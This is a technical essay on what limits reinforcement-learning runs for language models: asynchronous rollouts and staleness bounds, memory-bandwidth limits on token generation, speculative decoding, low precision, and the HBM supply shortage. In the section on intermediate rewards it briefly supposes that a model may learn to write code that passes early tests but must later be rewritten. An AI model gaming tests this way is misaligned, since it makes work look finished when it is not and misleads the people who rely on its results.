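Part of the waste is easy to avoid with continuous batching, which starts a new rollout in a slot as soon as the old one finishes. In *Olmo 3* the average rollout had 14,628 tokens and the limit was about 32,000, so without continuous batching up to 54% of the generating capacity would have been wasted. But continuous batching only works while there are rollouts left to start. In a synchronous system the queue empties near the end of every step, because the next batch has to wait for the new weights.

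### Asynchronous training

A run can avoid this by starting the next rollouts before the new weights are ready. Generation and training then run at the same time on separate chips, and the trainer learns from rollouts that an older version of the model generated. Staleness is the number of weight updates since that version.

Stale rollouts are a problem because they show what the old model would do, while the update is meant to improve the current one. Most systems correct for this by reweighting each token. If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the token counts 1.5 times as much. These ratios can become very large, so Wu and colleagues cap them, typically between 2 and 10. Most systems also set a staleness limit, K, and make the trainer wait when continuing would exceed it.

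A designer still has to decide what happens to unfinished rollouts when new weights arrive:

- DORA and Laminar let each rollout finish on the version that started it. Old and new versions then run side by side on different machines. As the old version's rollouts run out, the system gathers the remaining ones on a few machines and gives the rest the new weights.
- A system with partial rollouts switches to the new weights halfway through and carries on writing. LlamaRL does a form of this, and *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on another open model, calls it critical for RL with long rollouts. The chips must either recompute the stored results for all earlier tokens (the KV cache) after every update or carry on with results from the old weights.
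- The system can also throw away rollouts that take too long. This is simple but it biases the training data towards short answers.

Hu and colleagues measured the training signal by how much scores vary within a group. The signal was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, whose rollouts were about a quarter to a third longer than those of the very easiest problems. The hardest problems had the longest rollouts but a much weaker signal. These data support a weaker claim than the one Hu and colleagues argue for, which is that long rollouts carry the most useful signal and are therefore especially wasteful to throw away.

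The reported gains over synchronous training are large:

| System | Model | Chips | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaRL | 8 billion weights | 256 H100s | 2.5× per step |
| LlamaRL | 70 billion | 256 H100s | 4.0× per step |
| LlamaRL | 405 billion | 1,024 H100s | 10.7× per step |
| Laminar | 7 to 72 billion | Up to 1,024 H800s | 2.6× on average, 5.5× at best |
| DORA | 32 billion | 128 H800s | 2.1× |
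| DORA | About 500 billion, only some active per token | 4,096 accelerators | 3.6× to 6.2×, rollout stage only |

These numbers aren't comparable with each other, and they aren't all due to asynchrony. The 405-billion-weight model in LlamaRL is the clearest case. The synchronous baseline took 636 seconds per step and spread each copy of the model over 64 chips. Running generation and training in parallel, with 32 chips per copy, cut this to 241 seconds, a factor of 2.6. A further factor of four came from using still fewer chips per copy, processing more rollouts at once, and compressing the generating copy to 8 bits. For the two smaller models, a fairer comparison uses the same number of chips per copy before and after, and gives speedups of 1.8× and 3.1×.

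DORA also shows why a large gain in the rollout stage may not speed up the whole step much. On 64 chips, the trainer's idle time per step fell more than eightfold, from 14.9 minutes to 1.8. But the whole step became only 1.56 times as fast, because the rest of it grew from about 8 minutes to about 13. This is probably because the update had all the chips to itself in the synchronous system but had to share them with generation in DORA.

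### How much staleness is safe

Faster steps help little if the model learns less from each one. Sheng and colleagues tested this by tracking reward against clock time. Laminar, with a staleness of at most 4, reached the same reward 1.77 times as fast as the best alternative, the synchronous system, for the 7-billion-weight model and 1.59 times as fast for the 32-billion one. The other asynchronous systems processed tokens faster than the synchronous one, but they lost that advantage because their models learned less per token. Each system ran with its own settings and Laminar's designers did the testing, so the size of Laminar's lead may not carry over to other set-ups.

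Hu and colleagues compared rollouts from the newest version of the model with rollouts from slightly older versions. The older versions' rollouts were correct less often (55.6% against 58.9%), but the gap vanished among problems of similar difficulty. Hard problems take longer, so their rollouts are more likely to be stale by the time they finish. This is a good explanation of the gap, but it shows only that the older versions were about as good at the problems, not that the trainer learns as much from their rollouts. In a direct comparison over 100 steps, DORA with K = 3 kept close to the synchronous run but improved somewhat more slowly than with K = 1.

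LlamaRL's models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights sometimes became unstable when Wu and colleagues left out the correction for staleness. With the correction, the 8-billion-weight model matched synchronous training on three sets of maths problems. Wu and colleagues published no such comparison for the 405-billion-weight model, which had the largest speed-up.

Khatri and colleagues found that letting the trainer get up to 8 steps ahead of the generating machines worked best. They used an approach from *PipelineRL* (2025), in which the generating machines take up new weights in the middle of a rollout. Some tokens in PipelineRL runs are very stale, but the data were about as fresh as in a conventional run that makes 8 updates from each batch, judging by a statistical measure of how far the old and new models differ. Conventional runs in the same experiments were stable only up to 32 updates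 per batch.

The values of K are also in different units. In Laminar and DORA, each new version of the weights comes after 16 small updates, so a staleness of 4 versions can mean 64 small updates.

### A limit on calendar time

Staleness bounds put a floor under the length of a run. Suppose, as in DORA, that at most K versions of the model can have rollouts under way at the same time, and that every version starts at least one rollout that takes T hours. Version 1 starts at hour 0 and stays in use until hour T, so version K + 1 can't start before then. In the same way, version K + 2 has to wait for version 2, and so on. The run gets through at most K updates every T hours. For N updates:

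run time ≥ N × T ÷ K

A run with N = 1,000 updates, rollouts of T = 6 hours and K = 8 takes at least N × T ÷ K = 750 hours, or about 31 days. A synchronous run has K = 1 and takes at least 250 days. If K instead means how many updates old a rollout may be when the trainer uses it, one more update fits into the same time, and the minimum becomes N × T ÷ (K + 1), or about 28 days for K = 8. N and K must count the same kind of update, and T is the length of the longest rollout the lab insists on keeping, not the average length.

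The limit was already noticeable for the reasoning tasks of 2025. In one of Sheng and colleagues' tests on a 32-billion-weight model, the longest rollout took 828 seconds. If the longest rollout in every update took that long, a synchronous run of 7,400 updates, as many as in Khatri and colleagues' longest run, would take 71 days. With K = 8, it would take 9 days.

The number of chips doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose each update in the run with 6-hour rollouts uses 1,000 rollouts, and one chip can handle 20 at once (the 1,000 and the 20 are invented). With 8 versions in use, 8,000 rollouts are under way at any time, which keeps 400 generating chips busy. With fewer than 400, the number of chips limits the speed of the run. A lab with 100,000 chips would finish no sooner than one with 400. It could use the other 99,600 for other runs and experiments, but not to get this model sooner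 without changing the method.

### Tasks that take days

Developers want models that can work on their own for days, and the most direct way to train them is on tasks of that length. For 1,000 updates the limit is then:

| Longest rollout | Synchronous | K = 8 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 days | 1.3 days | 8 hours |
| 6 hours | 250 days | 31 days | 8 days |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 4 months | 1 month |
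| 3 days | 8 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| 1 week | 19 years | 2.4 years | 7 months |

T depends on how long the model takes, not how long a person would, so a task that takes an engineer a day may be much less of a problem than the table suggests. But T also includes everything else that has to happen before the trainer gets a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, 2026) makes this point about Periodic Labs, which wants to train models on the results of physical experiments. If a model needs only ten minutes to propose a recipe for a new material but the laboratory takes two days to make and test it, T is two days, and generating tokens faster would hardly help.

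The simplest remedy is to make each update larger. If the lab in the example used 4,000 rollouts per update instead of 1,000, and 250 of these updates taught the model as much as 1,000 smaller ones, the limit would fall from 31 days to 8 and the run could keep 1,600 chips busy instead of 400. Using more chips this way shortens the run, but the tradeoff probably gets worse as batches grow, because a bigger batch mostly makes the same update more accurate, and at some point the update is accurate enough.

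Intermediate rewards shorten T itself. If a grader can score a 6-hour task after every hour, the lab can train on each hour separately, and the limit drops to about 5 days. But unfinished work is hard to judge. A model that gets credit for passing tests after the first hour may learn to write code that passes them but has to be rewritten in the fifth hour, so the lab needs intermediate scores that predict the final result.

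Partial rollouts keep the newest tokens fresh, but the first tokens of a week-long rollout are still a week old when the final score arrives. Some systems therefore train only on the last segment, which a recent version of the model generated. This avoids the limit, but the decisions at the start of the task, which may matter most, get no training signal from that rollout. A rollout that lasts through a hundred updates may also have to rebuild its KV cache a hundred times, each time for a longer text.

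The remaining option is to use training methods that tolerate a much larger K, which Agarwal regards as key to getting enough training done when rewards come from slow experiments. If each task takes a week, a lab would need a K of about 230 to finish 1,000 updates in a month, far higher than the values at which the systems above have trained stably.

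## Why generating tokens is limited by memory bandwidth

Every time a model runs, the AI chip has to fetch the model's weights from the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside its processor before it can calculate with them. Whether the chip spends its time calculating or waiting depends on how much arithmetic it can do with each byte it fetches, which is usually very little when the model writes one token at a time.

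### Prefill and decode

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the whole input. All the input tokens are available from the start, so the chips process them in parallel, and one pass over the weights covers thousands of tokens. In decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, and each new token needs its own pass over the weights.

Decode also needs the KV cache, which stores the keys and values computed for all earlier tokens. The cache grows with the text, and in most models the chips read all of it again for every new token.

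A simple rule gives the time for either stage:

time = the larger of (arithmetic ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

It uses the larger term rather than the sum because a chip can load the weights for one layer while it computes the previous layer. A job is compute-bound if the first term is larger and bandwidth-bound if the second is larger.

### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

In May 2026 Epoch AI applied this rule to Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, running on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. Kimi has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token. But different tokens use different weights, so a batch of a few hundred sequences uses practically all of them at every step. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 GB. The rack's memory delivers 576 TB per second, so reading all the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds.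 The KV cache adds about 35,000 bytes per token of text.

Suppose B customers each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. Epoch AI's estimates, in milliseconds for the whole batch, are:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Data movement |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

Because prefill is compute-bound and decode is bandwidth-bound, a server can use chunked prefill to start processing the next batch's prompts on arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle during decode. For a batch of size B, the cycle then takes the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B, which are equal at a batch of about 870. Up to that size, a bigger batch lets more customers share each read of the weights. Beyond it, the load is compute-bound, so a bigger batch makes everyone wait longer without adding throughput. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the crossover falls to a batch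 of 130, because the arithmetic in prefill grows faster than the length of the input.

The figure of 870 is approximate because Epoch AI gives the arithmetic for decode as 0.3 × B in one place and 0.5 × B in another. The lower value fits its formulas better and would put the crossover at about 1,090.

### A rollout on the same rack

A reasoning rollout has the opposite shape, with a short prompt and a long output. Take 1,000 tokens in and 32,000 out. The text grows from 1,000 to 33,000 tokens during decode, so the average length is 17,000. At each step, every rollout in the batch needs:

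- 17,000 × 35,000 bytes = 595 MB of cache, which takes 1.03 microseconds to read
- 2 × 32 billion FLOP for the weights, which takes 0.09 microseconds at the rack's peak 4-bit speed of 720 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second
- arithmetic for attention, the part of the model that uses the cache. Epoch AI's 0.3 milliseconds per 1,000 tokens is 0.3 microseconds per token, of which 0.21 is attention at an average length of 8,500. At twice the length it is 0.42.

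Moving the data for a step therefore takes 0.87 milliseconds plus 1.03 microseconds per rollout, while the arithmetic takes 0.51 microseconds per rollout. Because data movement has a fixed time and also takes longer per rollout, no batch size makes decode compute-bound. With Epoch AI's higher figure, the arithmetic would take 0.91 microseconds per rollout, still less than the 1.03 for data movement. Prefill doesn't change this, since reading the prompt adds only about 0.004 microseconds when spread over 32,000 steps.

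A larger batch can't fix this because rollouts share the weights but each has its own cache. The calculation assumes that the rollouts are spread evenly between their first and last tokens, that weights take 4 bits and cache entries 8, and that the rack runs at its advertised speeds. But if the average text is shorter than about 2,500 tokens, the arithmetic for each rollout takes longer than reading its cache, and a big enough batch becomes compute-bound. At an average of 1,000 tokens, that would take about 16,000 rollouts on one rack.

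### From peak speed to real speed

Real systems run well below these speeds. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs from a public collection by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which has the same core design. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The 30% figure probably understates how well the memory performs, because it also reflects traffic between chips, which the model doesn't count separately.

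Independent evidence suggests that chips often can't use all their memory bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured small models serving a single user. Nvidia's L4, a cheap chip with slow memory, reached 81% of its peak bandwidth, but an H100 reached only 27%. The H100 has eleven times the L4's peak bandwidth, yet by these figures it moved data less than four times as fast. Faster memory alone may therefore do little to speed up small batches, such as the last few rollouts in a step. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the theoretical limits on decode, treats synchronization between chips as a separate limit, alongside bandwidth, memory capacity and arithmetic.

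With Epoch AI's three corrections, the example rollouts would run as follows:

| Rollouts at once on the rack | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each rollout | Time to write 32,000 tokens | Share of peak arithmetic in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12,000 | 121 | 4 minutes | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 88,000 | 88 | 6 minutes | 4% |
| 5,000 | 199,000 | 40 | 13 minutes | 10% |
| 20,000 | 260,000 | 13 | 41 minutes | 13% |

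The last row is close to the most that fits in the rack's 13.4 TB of memory. Even then, about seven-eighths of the arithmetic capacity goes unused.

### How many tokens the world can produce

Epoch AI scaled its corrected model up to all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. That is 3.4 million chips, with roughly 40% of the world's AI arithmetic capacity. If they all ran Kimi K2.6, they could produce:

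| Tokens in and out per request | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

Making the input 16 times longer reduces output 40-fold, because long inputs require more prefill and leave a larger cache to read at every decode step. The world's token capacity therefore depends on input length, and a shift towards agents that work through long documents or code can use up much of it even if demand for output doesn't grow.

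Epoch AI finds that total memory bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year and total arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold, so in the long run arithmetic would be the slower of the two. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, expect the opposite. They point out that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while bandwidth rose only 17-fold, and they think the gap will keep growing. Their figure is for 64-bit arithmetic on individual chips, which is a poor guide to the 4-bit and 8-bit work of today's models. But a recent example supports them. The GB300 rack has 50% more 4-bit arithmetic capacity than the GB200 and exactly the same bandwidth, so it would write the example rollouts no faster at a given batch size. (It has more memory, so it could hold more of them.)

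### Larger batches

There are several ways to ease the limit. Here is what some of them would do for the rack with 5,000 rollouts, by the same arithmetic:

| Change | Time per step | Tokens per second | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 ms | 199,000 | |
| 20,000 rollouts at once | 77 ms | 260,000 | 1.3× |
| KV cache at 4 bits instead of 8 | 17 ms | 303,000 | 1.5× |
| KV cache of 890 bytes per token | 8 to 9 ms | 560,000 to 600,000 | about 3× |
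| Speculative decoding, 3 tokens per step | 25 ms | 600,000 | 3.0× |
| Speculative decoding and a 4-bit cache | 21 ms | 725,000 | 3.6× |

These gains don't multiply. A 4-bit cache gives a 1.5× gain alone but only 1.2× when added to speculative decoding, because arithmetic then takes longer than moving the data.

Rollouts are much better suited to large batches than customers' requests are. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) note in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that the trainer has the whole batch of tasks at the start and can arrange them as it likes, whereas a server has to take requests as they come. Rollouts can also be generated more slowly, because nobody reads them as the model writes them. Epoch AI assumes that customers want at least 35 tokens per second. In SemiAnalysis's benchmarks of Kimi on the GB200 rack, each chip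 handles 733 tokens per second if every user gets 141, and 8,980 if every user gets 64. A lab that accepts rollouts at less than half the speed therefore gets about twelve times as many tokens from each chip. These totals may include input tokens, so the ratio is more informative than the levels.

But the lab still cares when the longest rollout finishes. A rollout of a million tokens takes 2 hours at 141 tokens per second and 4.3 hours at 64. If rollouts from at most 8 versions of the model can run at once, 1,000 updates take at least 10 days at the higher speed and 23 at the lower. In a synchronous system the batch also shrinks towards the end of every step, so the chips end up reading all the weights to generate tokens for only a few rollouts.

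### Compressed attention

A smaller cache reduces the memory traffic that batching can't. Kimi already compresses the keys and values it stores, and newer designs go much further. According to the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), when the text is a million tokens long, the larger V4 model needs 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, and 27% as much arithmetic per token. The model merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens and, in some layers, reads only the entries that look most relevant.

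Its successor shares one cache between several layers and stores it at 4 bits. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the main cache as 890 bytes per token, about a fortieth of Kimi's. If Kimi had a cache this small, reading it would take 0.03 microseconds per rollout at each step, less than the 0.09 microseconds of arithmetic on the weights. A large enough batch could then make long rollouts compute-bound, which no batch size can do with Kimi's actual cache. The batch would have to be very large, up to about 14,000 rollouts at peak speeds. Any arithmetic for attention would lower that number.

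The bandwidth limit on long rollouts therefore depends a good deal on how the developer designs the model. Compressed attention is also safe for RL, because the trainer and the rollouts both use it and so there is no mismatch between them. Its main drawback is that a developer has to commit to it early, and DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with it from the beginning. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash despite its smaller cache, but V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice as many weights, so this doesn't show that compression has no effect on performance.

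With the cache this small, the fixed delay of 5 milliseconds takes up more than half of each step in the table. Better software can reduce this delay. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a program that exchanges data between chips while they calculate, with speed-ups of 1.5× to 1.7× for ordinary inference and up to 1.96× for small batches, such as those at the end of a rollout stage.

### Lower precision

Storing each number in fewer bits reduces the bytes to move and usually speeds up the arithmetic too. Going from 16 bits to 8 ideally doubles the speed (*Jet-RL*, 2026). A slightly less accurate copy of the model is often fine for serving, but in RL it can ruin the training run, because the training algorithm treats the rollouts as samples from the model being trained.

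*TRIAGE* (2026) explains that rounding slightly changes the probability of each token, so the rounded model eventually picks a different token than the exact model would. Every later token depends on that choice, so the two outputs diverge. At 8 bits, the reweighting that labs use for stale rollouts is normally enough to correct for this. *FP8-RL* (2026) strongly recommends this reweighting and caps the probability ratio at 2.

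Generating rollouts at 4 bits can destabilize training. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, limits each number to one of eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), multiplied by a scale it shares with 15 neighbours. In *QUADS*, Zhuge, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran rollouts in this format with a 16-bit trainer, and training collapsed after about 150 steps. The average score on four benchmarks was 51%, compared with 73% for 16-bit rollouts.

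Zhuge and colleagues traced most of the damage to the activations, the intermediate results the model calculates as it runs, rather than to the weights. The trainer can match the rollout machines' weights by rounding its own in the same way. It can't match their activations this way, because the two sides calculate activations with different software and get slightly different numbers even before rounding. They therefore rounded the weights on both sides and added a second pass that corrects the worst activations, which brought the score back to 73%. Throughput was about 16% higher than with 8-bit rollouts, although peak arithmetic speed doubled.

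When memory bandwidth limits decoding, most of the benefit of low precision comes from shrinking the weights and the cache. Rounding the activations mainly speeds up arithmetic, which isn't the bottleneck. Labs can therefore get much of the gain without rounding the activations, which is the riskier part of the method. DeepSeek takes a similar approach with V4. The trainer rounds most of the model's weights to 4 bits before using them, and the rollout machines load the same 4-bit weights, so the model that generates the rollouts is also the one customers will get.

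Even at equal precision, the two sides can produce different results, because computers round after every addition and the order of the additions can depend on what else is in the batch. DeepSeek rewrote the code for its basic calculations so that a token's result is identical to the last bit wherever the token sits in a batch.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so the large model reads its weights and cache once for several tokens instead of once for each. It accepts or rejects each token by a rule that preserves its output probabilities, so a speculative rollout is as good a sample as an ordinary one. *EfficientRollout* (2026) therefore counts speculative decoding as lossless but excludes low precision, which changes the model's output.

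For serving, Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding makes decode about 3× faster but the whole process only 1.6× to 2× faster, because drafts don't help with prefill. Rollouts with short prompts have little prefill, so they could in principle get almost the full 3×, but the measured gains are smaller. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested the method at Nvidia on models with 8 billion weights. Generation became 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast, and the whole training step became 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast. Accuracy changed in the same way during training with and without drafts.

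Long drafts slowed generation in these tests. With 3 proposed tokens, the reasoning model gained 2.77 tokens per pass. With 7, it gained 3.48 but ran at only 0.71 times the speed of ordinary decoding, because the chips had to check every proposal, including the ones they rejected. *BubbleSpec* (2026) adds that the overhead of running a draft model reduces the gain at the large batch sizes typical of rollouts. Batching and speculation use the same idle arithmetic capacity, so they combine poorly at the start of a step. At the end of the step, when only the longest rollouts are left, extra chips barely help, but speculation does because it shortens the time each rollout takes.

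Using Nvidia's simulator, Iso and colleagues project that a draft model that predicts tokens would speed up generation by 3.5× and the run overall by 2.5×, for a model with 235 billion weights on 2,048 chips. They present such figures as an indication of the potential gains. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, is better evidence for large runs. It reports that rollouts became about 2 times as fast and the whole pipeline 1.7 times as fast, which implies that generation had taken around 80% of the time. The draft model has to keep learning during the run, or it falls behind the model whose tokens it predicts.

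### Separate hardware and on-chip memory

Since prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs bandwidth, a company can run them on separate groups of chips and send the KV cache from one group to the other. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites reports of substantially more throughput per chip from two systems that do this, Splitwise and DistServe. A maths rollout with a 1,000-token prompt has almost no prefill to separate, but an agent has more, because every web page or test log that a tool returns is new input the model must process. For RL, a more useful division is between rollouts, which need bandwidth, and the trainer, which needs arithmetic. Gholipour and colleagues list several systems that place the two on different types of chip.

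A more radical solution is to keep the model in SRAM, the very fast memory on the processor. Cerebras and Groq both built chips that do this, but Ma and Patterson write that language models soon became too large for them and that both companies had to add external memory. Cerebras's WSE-3, a 2024 chip the size of a dinner plate, has only 44 GB of SRAM. Kimi's weights alone would fill 12 of these chips, and the weights plus the caches of 5,000 rollouts would need about 80. Such chips are therefore poorly suited to enormous batches of rollouts. They make more sense when one long rollout determines how long the whole batch takes and the lab is willing to pay for speed.

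Ma and Patterson also propose new kinds of memory. Stacking memory on top of the processor would raise bandwidth, and because decode needs little arithmetic, the processor could run slowly enough to stay cool. High-bandwidth flash would hold about ten times as much as an HBM stack and read at the same speed. But flash wears out with repeated writing, so it can't hold a KV cache that changes with every token. They suggest using it for the weights, which stay fixed while a company serves a model. But in RL the weights change at every update, so a long run would rewrite the flash thousands of times.

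## Whether the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits rollouts and serving

In August 2026 SK Hynix, the South Korean company that makes the most HBM, broke ground on its first American plant, in Indiana. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said that day that he expected the memory chip shortage to last until the end of 2030, the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026).

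The argument that this shortage now makes HBM the binding constraint on AI has three premises: generating tokens takes memory bandwidth, bandwidth comes only from HBM, and HBM output grows more slowly than demand. The first mostly holds, because a chip working on long rollouts spends more time fetching data than calculating unless the model's cache is heavily compressed. Whether the other two hold depends on how the memory industry works.

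### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM is a stack of DRAM chips, the same kind of memory that computers and phones use as working memory. The manufacturer makes the DRAM on silicon wafers, runs vertical metal connections through each chip, grinds it thin and bonds 8 or 12 chips on top of one another. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* places HBM between very fast SRAM and ordinary DRAM modules, which are cheap but lack bandwidth. HBM is fast because it has many data connections, 1,024 in an HBM3E stack against 64 in an ordinary module. Each connection carries about 8 billion bits per second, so a stack delivers roughly 1 TB per second and a processor with eight stacks gets about 8 TB per second.

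Stacking also makes HBM hard to produce. If each layer of a 12-layer stack bonds correctly 99% of the time and one bad layer ruins the stack, 89% of stacks work, and lowering the per-layer rate to 98% cuts that to 78%. HBM also yields fewer bits per wafer than ordinary DRAM, so a factory that switches to HBM removes more bits of ordinary memory from the market than it adds in HBM.

The last step is packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors, sets the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon that wires them together, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections. A mistake at this step can waste a finished processor and all its memory.

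Only three companies supply HBM in volume outside China: SK Hynix, with about 57% of the market, Samsung and Micron. (American rules bar them from selling it to China, where no manufacturer can yet make it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.) Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* reports that the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group put the shortfall in wafers at more than 20% in March 2026, and said that adding wafers takes at least four to five years. A company has to build the factory, install its machines and get the process working before any memory reaches a customer. The announced plants fit that timetable:

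| Plant | Purpose | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, Idaho | Memory wafers | First wafers around mid-2027 |
| SK Hynix, Cheongju | HBM packaging and testing | Complete at the end of 2027 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek P5 | DRAM | 2028 |
| Micron, Hiroshima | HBM | First output in 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM | 2030 |

### Memory per chip and its cost

Chip designers have made the shortage worse by putting more memory on each chip. The Nvidia figures below come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* and from Epoch AI, and the others from Google's and Amazon's published specifications:

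| Chip | HBM | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Google TPU v6e | 32 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Google TPU v7 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 96 GB | 2.9 TB/s |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s |

Each B300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100, so Nvidia needs 3.6 times as many gigabytes to make the same number of chips. The B300's bandwidth is 2.4 times the H100's but no higher than the B200's, because the B300 has the same number of memory stacks as the B200. Its stacks are taller, and the extra layers add capacity without adding data connections.

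According to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026), HBM's share of component spending by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Their HBM spending grew from roughly $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025. Processor silicon accounts for only about 13% of component spending. With HBM at 63% of the total, a doubling of its price would raise the cost of a chip's components by 63%.

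Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, cites industry sources who think HBM prices could more than double in 2027, because Nvidia's Rubin chips will add to demand and HBM4, the next generation of memory, costs more to make. The forecast is hard to verify because the sources are anonymous and HBM contracts are private, and some of the sources may sell HBM themselves.

### The shortage in late 2026

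The manufacturers' results are better evidence. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion), almost 80% of its revenue, and Samsung's operating profit rose nearly ninefold to 107.4 trillion won, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Micron reported a gross margin of 87% on revenue of $54 billion. These results include products other than HBM, but manufacturers would not earn such margins if competitors could quickly make more memory.

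Buyers have responded by reserving supply years ahead. SK Hynix had sold its entire 2026 capacity well before the year ended (Maruccia, *SK Hynix boss says the memory chip shortage is going to last*). By October it had long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). eTeknix's *Samsung Has Reportedly Sold All Its DRAM for 2027* cites a Korean newspaper's claim that Samsung has also committed up to 70% of its 2030 supply.

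"Sold out" is sometimes too strong a description. Han (2026), in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*, reports that manufacturers have finished much of their negotiation over 2027 capacity, which leaves some of it open. Agreements for half of a company's capacity also don't show whether the other half is scarce.

Other buyers of memory also face higher prices and shortages. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that memory prices had risen six- or sevenfold and that buyers might still not get supply (Sean (2026), in *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin*). The research firm Gartner had forecast in February that combined prices for DRAM and solid-state drives would rise 130% by the end of the year, and that PC shipments would fall 10.4% and smartphone shipments 8.4%. The two price figures may cover different products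 and periods, so the gap between them doesn't show how far off Gartner's forecast was. eTeknix reports that manufacturers can meet only 60–70% of the demand for conventional DRAM, even though high prices have reduced that demand.

This limits how much AI companies can gain when memory manufacturers convert more factories to HBM. When ordinary DRAM was cheap, manufacturers gave up little by switching. Now phone and PC makers will pay high prices for DRAM made from the same wafers, and AI servers need ordinary DRAM as well as HBM.

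### A limit on chips and a limit on each chip

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) can limit AI in two ways. A shortage of HBM stacks limits how many chips manufacturers can build, and the bandwidth of a chip's stacks limits how fast the chip generates tokens. Only the bandwidth limit is specific to inference. Pretraining leaves much of a chip's bandwidth idle, but it runs on chips that also need HBM, so a shortage of stacks reduces pretraining along with other workloads.

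The two limits can even pull in opposite directions. Suppose manufacturers have 1 billion GB of HBM (an invented round number) to put into the racks of 72 Nvidia chips that Epoch AI used for its estimates. Chips in the GB200 rack carry about 186 GB each and chips in the GB300 rack 288 GB. The last row below is for Kimi K2.6 writing reasoning rollouts of 32,000 tokens, with each rack's memory almost full and with Epoch AI's corrections for real-world speed:

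| | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the HBM supports | 5.4 million | 3.5 million |
| Their combined bandwidth | 43 million TB/s | 28 million TB/s |
| Tokens per second | 19 billion | 13 billion |

A GB300 rack holds about 34,000 of these rollouts, compared with 20,000 for the rack with less memory, but it generates only about 5% more tokens per second because the two have the same bandwidth. The same amount of HBM therefore produces almost 50% more tokens when it is divided among chips with less memory. However, this requires 1.9 million more processors, along with their packaging and electricity. If those are plentiful and HBM is scarce, a lab that mainly wants reasoning rollouts should prefer chips with shorter HBM stacks.

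The larger memory is more useful for agents because an agent's KV cache takes up memory but uses no bandwidth while the agent waits for a test to run or for its user to reply. At Kimi's 35,000 bytes per token, a conversation of 262,000 tokens occupies 9.2 GB, so a GB200 rack has room for about 1,400 of them and a GB300 rack for about 2,200. If the cache doesn't fit, the server has to fetch it from slower memory or process the whole text again. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX* that long conversations of this kind now dominate production inference traffic. In their collection of coding sessions, more than 95% of the input was already cached from an earlier turn, and a server without the cache would have to process all of that input again.

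Agents used in RL also wait for tools, so they create the same demand for memory. The shift towards RL and longer reasoning therefore tightens the supply of HBM, because it gives designers a reason to put more memory on every chip, and the same supply then equips fewer chips.

### Whether anything can replace HBM

According to SemiAnalysis, all leading AI chips for generative models use HBM. Chips that keep the model in SRAM don't need HBM, but they have too little memory for big models and large batches. The second premise is therefore nearly true in the short run.

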